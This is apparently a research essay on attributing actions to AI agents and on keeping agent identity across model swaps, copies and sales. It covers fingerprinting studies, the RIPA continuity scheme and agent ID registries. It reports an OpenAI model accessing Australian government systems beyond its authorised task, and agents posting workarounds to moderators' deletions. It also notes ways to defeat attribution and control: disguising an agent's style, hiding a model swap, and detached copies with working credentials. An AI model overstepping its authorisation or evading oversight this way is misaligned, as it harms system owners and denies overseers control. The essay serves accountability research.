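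OpenAI's records established which system had acted, when, on what task and for whom. The company was both developer and operator, so there was no unknown customer to identify. It had authorised the research task but not the break-in. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", and apologised.

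OpenAI's records did not immediately produce a reliable account of the damage. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said that the model had created a small test file and that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. In its statement of 28 September, it said that the model had retrieved internal files and credentials and had written files. OpenAI said both times that the model had not accessed individual patients' records. Its two accounts conflict on credentials, although it wrote both from its own records within three weeks. Services Australia therefore still had to investigate for itself, even though the attribution was good.

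The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It says AI developers have "the greatest visibility" of what their models do, and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within set time limits. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty to report.

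The agencies' own logs would probably not have been enough to identify OpenAI. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used the same credentials that the bureau's public mapping tool gives every visitor's browser. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents fetched data through outside browsing and download services, so the institute's logs may show those services' addresses instead of OpenAI's.

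Hugging Face was in a similar position in July. Scientific American reported that the company had described its intruder as an autonomous agent framework that seemed to use a security research harness, but this description did not identify the agent's owner. Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI confirmed that the agent was its own, according to ORX, an association that tracks operational risk.

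Outsiders can sometimes infer more than a victim's logs contain. Fortune (2026) describes researchers who studied AI agents that left messages for one another on DseWiki, a German wiki. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. The activity then stopped abruptly after web addresses known to be linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers concluded that OpenAI staff had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. The timing suggests this, but only OpenAI's records could confirm whether its staff stopped the agents, and which ones.

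### Recognising a coding agent by its style

An investigator without such records can compare an agent's work with examples of known origin. Researchers have tried this on GitHub, where developers often submit an agent's code under their own names.

In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) used 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. He measured 41 features of each request, such as the length of its description, the number of files changed and the share of *commits* (saved changes) with multi-line messages. He then trained a program that combines many small decision trees to predict the agent from these features, and tested it on requests it had not seen.

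The program achieved an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of the program's identifications that are right, with recall, the share of an agent's requests that the program finds. The 97.2% is an average weighted by the number of requests, and Codex made 65% of them. A simple average across the five agents is about 89%. For Claude Code, which made the fewest requests, the program found only 57% of them and mistook many of the rest for Devin's.

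The program may also have learned from labels that agents attach to their own work, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, which a user can delete in seconds. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) therefore removed the agents' names, links and standard templates before running a new test.

| Agent | Pull requests | F1 in the first study | F1 from text alone, self-identification removed |
|---|---|---|---|
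| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The two columns use different features, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the labels. The second study measured that effect by restoring every label, which raised Claude Code's score from 0.45 to 0.72 but the weighted average only from 0.95 to 0.97. Most of the agents can therefore be recognised without their labels, mainly from how they describe a change, while the code itself contributed almost nothing.

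The later study also corrects the earlier one's description of Codex. In the earlier study, multi-line commit messages were the best feature for identifying Codex, and Ghaleb took this to mean that Codex writes unusually detailed messages. In fact, its messages are unusually short. A feature can help identify an agent that scores low on it, and the labels had added extra lines to other agents' messages.

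The first study did not test human work. The second separated human from agent pull requests with an F1 of 0.89, but on a sample with equal numbers of each, and most projects do not have that balance. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on commits in their natural proportions, drawing on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, with the agents' signatures removed. Agents had written 5.9% of the commits in the test.

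The best detector gave a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time. But no detector had a precision above 33%, so at least two-thirds of flagged commits were labeled human. Some of these may have been unsigned agent work, since "human" in this study means only that the researchers found no sign of an agent. One detector also did little better than chance at identifying Claude Code's commits when the researchers left them out of the training data. Another's performance on Copilot fell sharply within ten months, as fewer of Copilot's commits used a standard template. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help decide which commits to review but can't replace a record made at the time.

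The maintainer of a media player closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines, commenting that it was probably AI-generated. More than 240 users endorsed the comment. The contributor replied that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The commits carried no agent signature, and no detector or other available evidence could establish who was right.

Even a perfect result from these methods would identify only the product, such as Claude Code, and not which user's agent did the work. For Rathbun, the result would be "an OpenClaw agent", which the account's profile had already suggested. The instruction file also shaped the agent's style by telling it to be brief and to swear, so an operator could disguise an agent by editing the file.

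It might be possible to fingerprint a single instance by its habits. Ghaleb added new agents to his system from as few as ten labelled pull requests, but these too were products rather than single instances. A fingerprint of one instance might not distinguish it from its copies, which would start with the same instructions and memories, and probably the same habits.

### Has the provider swapped the model?

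A related kind of test checks whether a provider has quietly replaced the model behind a service. The tester collects many answers from the genuine model to a fixed set of prompts, sends the same prompts to the service, and compares the two sets of answers to see whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Single answers are of little use because a model usually gives varied replies to the same prompt.

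Suppose the genuine model opens 30% of its replies with "Certainly" and a substitute opens 10% that way. With 100 replies from each, the expected difference of 20 percentage points is about 3.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so the swap would probably be detectable. With ten replies from each, the difference is only about 1.2 times the standard error, and chance could easily account for it. A practical test would compare many features of the text, but it would still need enough replies.

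A significant difference does not prove a swap, because new instructions, different settings or a compressed version of the same model can also change the answers. A daily test with a 1% false-positive rate would also raise three or four false alarms a year. A provider that recognises the test prompts could hide a swap by sending them to the genuine model and everyone else's prompts to a cheaper one.

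Rosa could have run such a test in May to find out that her provider had changed the model that month. Running it in November would show only which model the provider was serving then. The wholesaler could not use the test to find out which of Tomas's two agents ordered the wheels, because both could be using the same model. Shambaugh could not have tested Rathbun's models this way either, because he had no direct access to them and the agent's instructions and memory would have influenced every reply.

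### One match among 10,000 candidates

Suppose someone did build a test for identifying a single instance, and it matches the guilty agent 95% of the time and an innocent one 1% of the time. An investigator applies it to 10,000 agents, one of which wrote the post.

The test will probably match the guilty agent. It will also match about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. The chance that any particular match is the right one is therefore:

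0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.01 × 9,999) = 0.95 ÷ 100.94 ≈ 0.94%

The test is wrong about an innocent agent only once in 100, but there are so many innocent candidates that an investigator who named the operator of a matching agent would be wrong more than 99 times in 100. Horikawa and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because human commits outnumbered agent commits by about 16 to 1.

Further evidence helps if it is independent of the first test. Suppose the guilty agent was certainly active at a known hour, and only one in 100 innocent agents was active then. About one innocent match would remain, and the chance of identifying the right agent would rise to about 49%. A second test of writing style would add much less, because an innocent agent that resembles the guilty one on the first test is likely to resemble it on the second.

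Comparing styles therefore works better after records have narrowed the field. If server logs had reduced the candidates to ten, a match on the same test would be right about 91% of the time. That figure assumes that the other nine are unrelated to the agent that acted. If one of them is a copy of it, both will probably match, and the investigator can't tell from the test which of them acted.

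## When the model, memory or operator changes, is it still the same agent?

By November, Rosa's agent has a new name, model, computer and owner, and a copy of it works in Tomas's second shop. Whether the agent that ordered the 400 wheels is still the one Rosa set up depends on what has to stay the same for it to count as the same agent. There are at least five candidates: the model, the memory and instructions, the behaviour, the keys and accounts, and the responsible operator.

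### Five criteria of continuity

Under the model criterion, an agent continues as long as the same trained system makes its decisions. The model has a large effect on what an agent does, but one model can run millions of agents for unrelated customers, and this criterion doesn't distinguish between them. It would also mean that Rosa's agent ended in May, during an outage she may not have noticed.

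Identifying an instance by its memory and instructions fits better with the idea that it has its own history. Arbel and colleagues trace this approach, called psychological continuity, to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. On the view they attribute to him, mental states belong to one thinker if they interact in the right way. Notes that Wren wrote in February still shape Finch's orders in October, so on this view the two names belong to one agent. However, files can be copied perfectly, so two agents can meet this criterion at once. Arbel and colleagues also compare an agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank over the years, and conclude that psychological continuity alone doesn't settle when the old agent has gone.

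Under a behavioural criterion, an agent stays the same if it keeps acting the same way. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, proposed measuring an agent's identity by how identifiable, continuous, persistent and consistent it is. Customers want the agent they deal with tomorrow to act like today's. But two agents that unrelated people set up from the same template may also act alike.

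Most online services identify users by their keys and accounts. To the wholesaler, anyone who logs in as Finch is the same customer. This is easy to check, but a thief with the password would pass the test, and an agent might fail it after its operator replaced a leaked key.

By the last criterion, an agent is the same if the same person or organisation answers for it. This gives an injured party someone to approach. But it would make Finch a new agent on the day of the sale, although nothing in its files had changed, and it would count Tomas's two agents as one.

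### RIPA: identity, memory and body

Zhao and Zhao combine memory and instructions with a rule about authority. Their proposal, Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents (RIPA), describes the lasting part of an agent at time *t* as a set of three things:

P(t) = (I(t), M(t), B(t))

*I* is the identity record, including the agent's name, relationships and values. *M* is its private memory and unfinished work. *B* is its executable body, including its code and prompts, and has a revision number.

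These three parts can change, but each version must be traceable to the one before. When an operator only moves the agent to a new model or machine, the identity version and the body revision must stay the same. The memory may grow, as long as an auditor could confirm that it continues the old one. Rewriting the agent's values or code is a separate change that needs its own authorisation.

A valid move has to satisfy six conditions, which Zhao and Zhao call continuity invariants:

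1. **Identity and lineage:** the agent keeps its identity version and its traceable line of descent.
2. **Memory:** memory and unfinished work continue from the earlier record, with no silent reset.
3. **Body:** the new deployment runs the same revision of the code, unless someone has separately approved another.
4. **Authority:** at most one cooperating copy can act as the agent at any time.
5. **Capability:** any abilities gained or lost in the move are visible, and they don't count as a change of identity.
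6. **Self-description:** the names of the model, machine or chat account don't replace the agent's own name.

The authority condition matters most for attribution. Two copies of an agent can hold identical memories and give the same answer when asked who they are, but only one may continue as the agent. RIPA enforces this with a counter called an authority epoch. Before a move, the old copy stops accepting work and the software raises the counter. The software then saves a checkpoint, verifies the saved files, connects the new model and accounts, and loads the memory. The new copy starts work only after a final check. Software that respects the counter rejects anything the old copy tries to do under the earlier number.

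An agent that takes over an earlier one's identity or history is its *successor*. Under RIPA, trusted human custodians decide which copy becomes the successor. The agent can help prepare and check the move, but it can't approve its own successor unless the custodians have deliberately delegated that power. If the move fails, the old copy can't resume until a person confirms that the new one isn't running.

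Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent between hosts and models, then moved newly created agents from one harness, Codex, to another, Muse, and back during an arithmetic task. All five ordinary round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five matching runs without a move. In a further run, the researchers killed the process before it could reply. The agent resumed from its checkpoint and finished the task once, and the software rejected a reply that carried the interrupted attempt's number.

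An operator supervised all of these round trips, and the tasks needed no tools. RIPA also assumes that every copy cooperates. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that it can't stop a detached copy that has its own working credentials. The services the copy uses would have to revoke those credentials or check the authority epoch themselves. The agent in Tomas's second shop is such a copy, because it has the same logins as the agent in the first and the wholesaler's website doesn't check the epoch.

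### Does behaviour survive a new model?

An agent could meet all six conditions and still act differently after a move. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measured such changes. They gave three models the same persona and the same invented memories of having resisted pressure to break rules. The agents then made workplace decisions in which following a rule was inconvenient, for example because a manager wanted to skip a step. Each model faced 96 test items from 12 regulated fields, with five runs per item under each of four experimental conditions, for 5,760 runs in total.

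One condition repeated the original set-up in a fresh session. A model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers counted a swap as drift only if the difference was larger than this variation and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

| Comparison | Difference in compliance, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma minus GLM | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma minus DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
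| DeepSeek minus GLM | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |
| Gemma, repeated | −0.8 | −2.5 to 0.8 |
| GLM, repeated | −0.5 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| DeepSeek, repeated | 0.2 | −2.9 to 3.1 |

After pressure, Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. By the researchers' standard, a swap between Gemma and either of the other models changed the agent's conduct. The evidence for the swap between Gemma and DeepSeek is weak, because the interval almost reaches zero and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result for DeepSeek and GLM doesn't show that those models are interchangeable, because the interval allows for a difference of up to 3.5 points and two models with equal averages could fail on different tasks.

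The same persona and memory files raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. Before each scenario, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and in every run it expressed a strong commitment to the rules. An operator who checked a new model only by asking such questions would not have noticed any change in compliance.

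The study used multiple-choice decisions and a short set of notes written by the researchers. An agent with a year of its own notes, many of them in a style that suits its old model, might change more or less than these agents did.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

An agent can also appear to change identity while its model stays the same. In February 2026 an agent named Paul, which ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a customised OpenClaw harness, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also claimed it couldn't message the user on Discord, the chat service they were using. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, set out to reproduce the incident.

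He first suspected the agent's "heartbeats", automated messages that wake it on a schedule to check for work. But in 46 tests with Paul's persona in place, heartbeats never caused the problem. The cause was in the harness's source code. The harness put the persona into the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, when a session began, but when the session resumed it restored only the conversation history.

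In the main experiment, 37 of 40 sessions without the restored persona went wrong in at least one way, such as treating Paul as a third party, compared with none of the 20 sessions that kept the persona. One heartbeat was enough to cause failure, and further heartbeats did not make it more likely. But in 20 sessions where the agent had just talked with a person as Paul, it kept talking as Paul even without the persona. Restoring the persona on the next message prevented the failure in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

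A return to normal conversation was not a reliable sign that the persona had returned. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?", only one answered as Paul, and the rest identified themselves primarily as Claude. All 17 agents that had kept the persona throughout answered as Paul. He refined the scoring scheme after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave similar counts, 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. He tested one model family on one set-up, so other agents may behave differently. OpenClaw has since changed its default to send the persona every time.

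Paul's operator, accounts, model and stored files had not changed, but an investigator who relied on the agent's answer would have concluded that a different agent was present. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the sequel to *Agent Identity Evals*, describes cases that could lead to the reverse mistake, where an agent claims an identity that the underlying state of its software doesn't support. To find out which instructions were in force, an investigator needs a log of what the harness sent to the model, because the files on disk show only what it could have sent.

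### Recalling an identity and proving one

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) introduced PAI-Bench, a benchmark that tests separately whether an agent can remember its identity, describe it and act on it. Zhao and Zhao invented 16 identities, installed each on three models and asked 32 questions in each case, which produced 1,536 answers. Each identity had a "direct parent", the identity that came before it.

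When the researchers asked for the parent's name, the agents gave it in all 48 combinations of identity and model. When they asked for a four-sentence description of who the agent was and where it came from, only one of the 48 descriptions included the parent. In a follow-up with eight identities, the number of descriptions that contained the agent's name, its parent and its collaborator's form of address rose from none to seven when the researchers asked for each detail explicitly. An agent that doesn't mention a predecessor may therefore still have a record of one.

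PAI-Bench has not yet tested whether an identity survives a change of model, because every model started with a fresh installation. Its overall scores also depend on which AI model marks the answers. Claude marked one set of 768 answers an average of 12.5 percentage points lower than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did.

The benchmark doesn't authenticate agents. For authentication and the attribution of past events, Zhao and Zhao cite *SoulAuth* (KunYuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that gives each person or long-lived agent a permanent record, an "ActorIdentity". The system links keys, accounts, login sessions and running software to this record, but none of them defines it. It has ten rules. For example, replacing a key does not create a new actor, later changes to a record must not alter who is listed as responsible for past events, and no actor may receive another's retired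 identifier. If X had applied a similar rule to handles, strangers could not have taken over Clawdbot's old one.

KunYuan and colleagues are especially concerned about logins that succeed but are credited to the wrong actor. If an attacker attached their own key to Finch's record, every signature would pass the mathematical check and the log would list the attacker's actions under Finch's name. They also distinguish continuity of identity from continuity of mind or behaviour. SoulAuth can record that Finch was one actor before and after the model change in May, but that record doesn't show whether the new model acts like the old one.

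The first release of the software passed 61 checks of whether it followed the architecture, but did not satisfy nine others. Some past events still point to a human user's number instead of an ActorIdentity, so SoulAuth only partly provides the attribution of past events, which is one of the two things Zhao and Zhao cite it for. The list of changes that an ActorIdentity survives includes new keys and new machines, but not copying or sale.

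### Five hard cases

The criteria give different answers when several things change or when more than one agent continues.

| Case | Same model? | Same memory and instructions? | Same behaviour? | Same keys and accounts? | Same operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model swap overnight | No | Yes | Needs testing | Yes | Yes |
| Restored backup | Usually | Up to the backup date | Mostly | Usually | Yes |
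| Two copies that both continue | Yes, both | Yes, both, until they diverge | Yes, both, at first | Yes, both | Yes, if one person runs both |
| Merger of two agents | Depends on the choice of model | Partly, for each | Needs testing | Depends on which accounts remain | Depends on who ran them |
| Sale with memory intact | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes | No |

RIPA treats an overnight model swap as a move by one continuing agent. For attribution, the time of the swap matters most. If the model changed at 2:00 and the agent placed an order at 2:10, the new model made that decision, even if the agent was working from notes the old model wrote.

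**A restored backup.** Suppose Finch orders the wheels on Tuesday and Tomas restores Monday's backup on Thursday. The agent now has no memory of the order and may honestly deny it. The order is still part of Finch's history, so the action log should be stored where a restoration can't overwrite it. RIPA would allow the restoration as an authorised memory repair, but not as a silent reset. The backup may also contain a password or permission that Tomas cancelled on Wednesday. KunYuan and colleagues warn that restoring old data must not make cancelled credentials valid again.

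When an agent is copied and both copies continue, RIPA allows them to run as one agent if something coordinates their authority. If they diverge under separate control, they become separate agents with a common ancestor. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), working within a theory of consciousness, similarly treats two copies as distinct as soon as they split, even if they contain identical information, provided that each has its own physical history. Although Tomas now has two agents, neither the debts from before the copying nor the credit limit that Finch earned should double.

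If two copies of an agent pursue the same goal in the same way, restricting one may achieve little, even when the investigator has correctly identified the copy that acted. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, who don't care which of them succeeds as long as one does, so punishing Anna alone would not deter them.

**A merger of two agents.** Tomas might later close the second shop and combine both agents' notes. The merged agent would "remember" ordering the wheels even if only one of its predecessors had done so. Unless each note shows which agent wrote it, the merger destroys the evidence of which agent did what. Zhao and Zhao leave open the problem of how to merge divergent memories. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), drawing on a workshop of researchers, companies and regulators, argue that agent IDs must account for copies and mergers and record an agent's genealogy and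 authorisations.

When Rosa sells the shop, Finch keeps its memory and seems to be the same agent by every criterion except its operator. RIPA's list of operations covers restarts, moves, updates, copies and forks, but not a change of custodian. Its rules can show that Rosa authorised the agent's earlier successors, but they don't specify how she gives Tomas the power to authorise later ones.

### Why behaviour and responsibility can part

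Suppose Finch ordered the wrong brakes in April, shortly before its model changed, and the new model would never make that mistake. Rosa still owes the wholesaler for the brakes. If changing the model cancelled the debt, any operator could avoid a bill by editing one line in a settings file.

If a stranger sets up an agent with Finch's old model and a copy of its instructions, that agent might well order the wrong brakes in the same circumstances. But it has not ordered anything, and the stranger owes nothing. It is less clear whether Tomas owes anything. He now runs the agent that placed the order, and it still remembers doing so, but he did not run it in April. Whether he took on the debt when he bought the shop depends on the law and the terms of the sale, which can't be determined by testing Finch's behaviour.

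Behaviour still matters to Tomas because an agent that has made a mistake may repeat it, so he needs tests of how the agent acts now. The wholesaler, who wants to know whom to bill, needs a dated record of who ran the agent.

Reputation systems often use one record, such as a seller's rating, both to reward or punish past conduct and to help others predict future conduct. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) identify eight conditions for such a system to work, including a persistent identity, consistent behaviour, sensitivity to punishment and a strong deterrent to starting again under a new name. They argue that AI agents fail to meet these conditions. An operator can replace the model, prompts or memory while the rating stays attached to the name, and an agent may not experience a bad rating as a punishment. They conclude that it is better to constrain and monitor agents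 while they act than to rate and punish them afterwards.

This is a good argument against relying on an agent's rating but a weaker one against penalizing the operator. Rosa has money to lose and can remember a fine, so a penalty may change how she runs her agent even if Finch's memory is blank. That only works if somebody can find the operator, which nobody has publicly done for MJ Rathbun.

### A new identity or a new version?

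If Tomas replaces Finch's model and rewrites half its instructions, a registry could create a new identity linked to the old one, or keep the old identity and add an entry to its version history.

The main argument for a new identity is that trust in the old agent may not apply to the new one. The wholesaler raised Finch's credit limit after months of sensible orders, but those orders came from a different model with different instructions. Kang and colleagues found that changing the model alone can alter an agent's decisions. A new identity would prompt the wholesaler to reconsider the limit. Links between identities can also represent copies and mergers, since one agent can have several descendants and a merged agent has more than one parent.

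This approach fails if operators can omit the link. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses an agent that can take what others have entrusted to it, lose its reputation and pay to build a new identity. Suppose the agent holds $5,000 of customers' money, its reputation is worth $2,000 in future profit, and a new identity costs $50. If it faces no other penalty, it gains $2,950 by taking the money. A bad rating therefore deters cheating much less when a new identity is cheap.

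Keeping one identity makes an agent's past easier to find. It also avoids having to decide which changes are large enough to create a new agent, a decision that would come up several times a day for a harness that switches models during outages. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law already treats a corporation as one entity even after all its parts have changed, and can hold it responsible even if nobody knows which employee did wrong.

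Reputation also works less well when records are hard to find. Hu and colleagues cite a result from evolutionary game theory: reputation can sustain cooperation only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the recipient. If helping costs $10 and is worth $40, people must know each other's reputations more than a quarter of the time. Unlinked identities lower *q* because they make an agent's record harder to find.

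The drawback of a single identity is that new software benefits from the old software's record. A customer who sees a high rating next to Finch's name may never open the version history and see that the model changed yesterday.

Giving a changed agent a new identity stores the same information as keeping one identity with a version history, provided that links between old and new identities are compulsory and public. The main difference is that a careless reader may overlook an old debt when the identity is new, or trust an untested model when the identity stays the same. For attribution, losing the connection to past actions is worse, so one identity with a version history seems preferable when a single agent changes its name, model or machine. A wholesaler that gives the agent credit can still require new tests before it renews the credit limit.

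Copies should have new identities linked to their common ancestor, because a single version history can't show which of two agents acted. A merged agent should have a new identity linked to both predecessors. A sale doesn't require a new identity, but the record must include the date control passed from Rosa to Tomas.

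## What do agent ID schemes record, and do the records survive a change?

A version history, or a link between an agent and its copy, is useful only if someone keeps it where others can look it up. Chan and colleagues outlined one such record in 2024. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) and *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) propose two more. China has also published a series of national standards that includes identity codes for agents.

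Hood's and Drake's proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless their authors replace them. Neither is a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted either one.

### A container for facts about one instance

Chan and colleagues describe an ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes. An attribute is any fact that could help someone decide whether to deal with an AI instance, or help them investigate it afterwards. Attributes can include the instance's past behaviour, its properties, the context it works in and its relationship to other instances.

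Wren's attributes might include the name of the company that runs its model, a system card (a developer's description of an AI system and its test results), reports of past incidents and the IDs of its subagents. Some of these facts would apply only to Wren, and others to every agent on the same version of the model. Chan and colleagues consider existing identifiers too coarse for this. A user account distinguishes one customer's agents from another's, but not two agents of the same customer. An API key usually belongs to one user or device and doesn't identify an agent across different services.

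The paper explores how deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for users, could implement IDs. A chatbot company, for example, could attach an ID to every session it hosts. Rosa runs Wren's harness on her own computer, so she would have to issue the ID herself or find someone else to do it. The wholesaler would then have to decide whether to trust the issuer.

A service can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it in transit, the named author wrote it, it belongs to the instance that presented it, and the author is trustworthy. Chan and colleagues suggest existing tools for the first three conditions: encrypted connections against tampering, signatures against forgery, and standards that bind a claim to a piece of content. These tools would not be enough for Tomas's two shops, because if the second agent has the first one's keys, it can present the first one's ID and pass every technical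 check.

Not every service needs to see every attribute. For example, it might be appropriate to share a user's legal identity only with government authorities, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a recipient could still pass it on.

The unit they identify can be very small. In a chat, regenerating a reply creates a new instance. They also mention identifiers for an instance during a set period. These would suit the outage in May, because one could cover Wren before the harness switched models and another could cover it afterwards.

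Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where an AI system could have a large effect, for example by moving money or contacting people. They list privacy and security risks among the limitations and say the wider social consequences are uncertain.

### From an action back to its owner

AGTP, the Agent Transfer Protocol, is a proposed set of rules for messages between agents and services. Hood's draft adds identifiers that should let an investigator start from one action and work back to an owner with a legal identity:

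1. An organisation called a governance platform registers the agent and signs a founding document, the Agent Genesis, which includes the owner's identifier.
2. Software calculates the hash of the Agent Genesis. The result, 64 characters long, is the agent's permanent Agent-ID.
3. The agent sends its Agent-ID and its Owner-ID with every request. Services must reject a request that has no Owner-ID.
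4. Every request and response gets its own number, and so does any action that changes something. If a governance system checks whether the agent may act, the check and its verdict get numbers too.
5. The agent that responds to the request puts these numbers into a signed record, along with the hash of its own previous record.

The draft also distinguishes the owner from the principal. Suppose the cycling club asks Wren for four wheels. Wren's record of the request lists Rosa as the owner. It also lists the club as the principal if the club presents a login that Wren's server can check. Wren then orders the wheels from the wholesaler, whose agent writes the next record. That record must link to Wren's because it continues Wren's action. An investigator could use the link to reconstruct the delegation chain from the order back to the club. If the wholesaler has only an ordinary website, nobody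 writes the second record and the chain stops at Wren.

In *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), the governance platform logs five kinds of event in an agent's status: issue, revocation, suspension, reinstatement and deprecation. The platform signs each entry, so an agent can't rewrite its own status. Revocation doesn't delete the Agent-ID or free it for reuse. Records from before the revocation remain valid, but investigators should treat later ones as suspect.

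An Owner-ID leads to a document that is supposed to contain the owner's legal identity, but Hood has not yet defined that document's format. He also has not yet defined how governance platforms would handle each other's requests for records when an action involves several agents. The June version of the identifier draft expired on 3 December 2026.

### An identity anchored in hardware

Drake models his registry on the system for internet domain names. One registry operator keeps the master database, competing companies called registrars enrol agents, and a governance authority accredits them all. That authority doesn't exist yet, so the draft provides for an interim operator.

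Each agent receives a permanent identifier made of "id" and 20 random consonants in groups of five. Consonants alone can't spell a word, so nobody has a reason to register thousands of identities hoping to get an attractive one. An agent can also have a readable handle, such as "crusty", that leads to the same record.

The agent proves that it controls the identity by signing with a key, and Drake's tiers describe how well that key is protected. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip holding keys that software can use but can't copy out. To enrol an agent with a TPM, the registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip and confirms that the chip holds the agent's signing key. It then calculates a fingerprint of the chip and checks the registry to see whether another agent has used that chip. If none has, the registry creates the record and reserves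 the chip for the new agent permanently, even if that agent is later retired.

| Tier | Where the key is | Can someone copy the key? | Does each identity need its own device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A TPM in a computer | Very difficult | Yes |
| Portable | A security token or smart card | Very difficult | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected part of a processor | Difficult, if the maker confirms where the key is | No |
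| Virtual | A cloud provider's protected storage | Depends on the provider | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | Yes | No |

The sovereign and portable tiers make a Sybil attack expensive. If a security token cost $25, buying one for each of the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook advertised would cost $37.5 million. The declared tier requires no hardware, so the expense only protects services that insist on a higher tier. It also does little against a single troublesome agent such as MJ Rathbun, whose operator would have needed only one token.

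A dishonest registrar could defeat the scheme by inventing chips. The registry would detect two agents with the same fingerprint, but Drake acknowledges that it couldn't detect made-up fingerprints that were all different. A service that trusts a tier therefore also has to trust the registrar that assigned it.

The registry's record contains the permanent identifier, the current registrar, the enrolment date, the handle, the history of the agent's keys and devices, and whether the agent is still operating. It may also include the date when control last changed, such as when the agent added a device. Drake excludes capabilities, reputation, contact details for the operator and other facts that can change. Other organisations may publish such facts separately and link them to the identifier. A registrar may keep the operator's contact details but doesn't have to, so an investigator could learn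 that one identity acted in both March and November without learning how to contact its operator.

To replace a computer, the agent enrols the new device and approves the change with a key that is already active. If the agent loses its only device, nobody can restore control. Only an active key can retire the identity, and no registrar, registry operator or authority can revoke it. Drake describes these as decisions by the agent, but in practice anyone who controls the key can make them. If a thief took Finch's only token, Tomas could ask the wholesaler to refuse it but could not disable it in the registry.

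In May, the fourth version of Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026) allowed a record to include the operator's email address and a link to a successor identity. An operator or registrar could retire an identity. Any organisation with a web domain could run its own section of the system, so one chip could back an identity in each section. By October, the system had only one section for real agents, which closed that loophole. But it had also dropped the email address, the only field that could have helped identify the agent's operator, and the successor links, so the registry's record no longer has a place to show that one identity descends from another.

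Drake runs a registrar, 1id.com, which is in beta. The two services he lists as accepting its credentials, an email provider and a chat platform, are also his and are at an earlier stage. The reference registry can create a record and check for duplicates, but it can't yet process the other changes registrars are supposed to send it. The October procedure for enrolling a TPM has run only as a proof of concept, on four chips.

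### China's identity codes

China's government-backed series, *Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection* (GB/Z 185-2026), has seven parts. A state standards institute worked on them with more than 70 companies, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). Two of the parts cover identity. One sets out how to structure, assign and manage identity codes, and the other covers registration, accounts, credentials and authentication.

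A registration service provider verifies the agent, then creates an account, allocates an ID code and issues credentials. The codes are hierarchical, and each belongs to exactly one agent. After registration, the system allows updates, suspension, reactivation and revocation. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact. Another part of the series covers how to describe each agent's abilities and update those descriptions, so the abilities are separate from the ID code and can change.

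Revocation clearly distinguishes the codes from Drake's registry. If a provider can revoke a code, it can cut off an agent whose operator has lost control of it, but it could also cut off an agent whose operator has done nothing wrong. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's explanation doesn't specify who may order a revocation or on what grounds.

"GB/Z" denotes a national guidance document, which companies may follow voluntarily. The ministry presents the series as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI Plus" policy, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. That gives the series more institutional weight than either Internet-Draft, but it doesn't by itself oblige Tomas to register Finch.

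"One code per agent" also doesn't settle how to count agents. If Finch gets a new model, the rule doesn't determine whether it is still the agent that received the code. The ministry's explanation doesn't cover model changes, sales or copies.

### The same four changes in each design

The table applies a new name, a new model, a new operator and a copy to all four designs.

| Change | Chan and colleagues | Hood | Drake | GB/Z 185-2026, as the ministry explains it |
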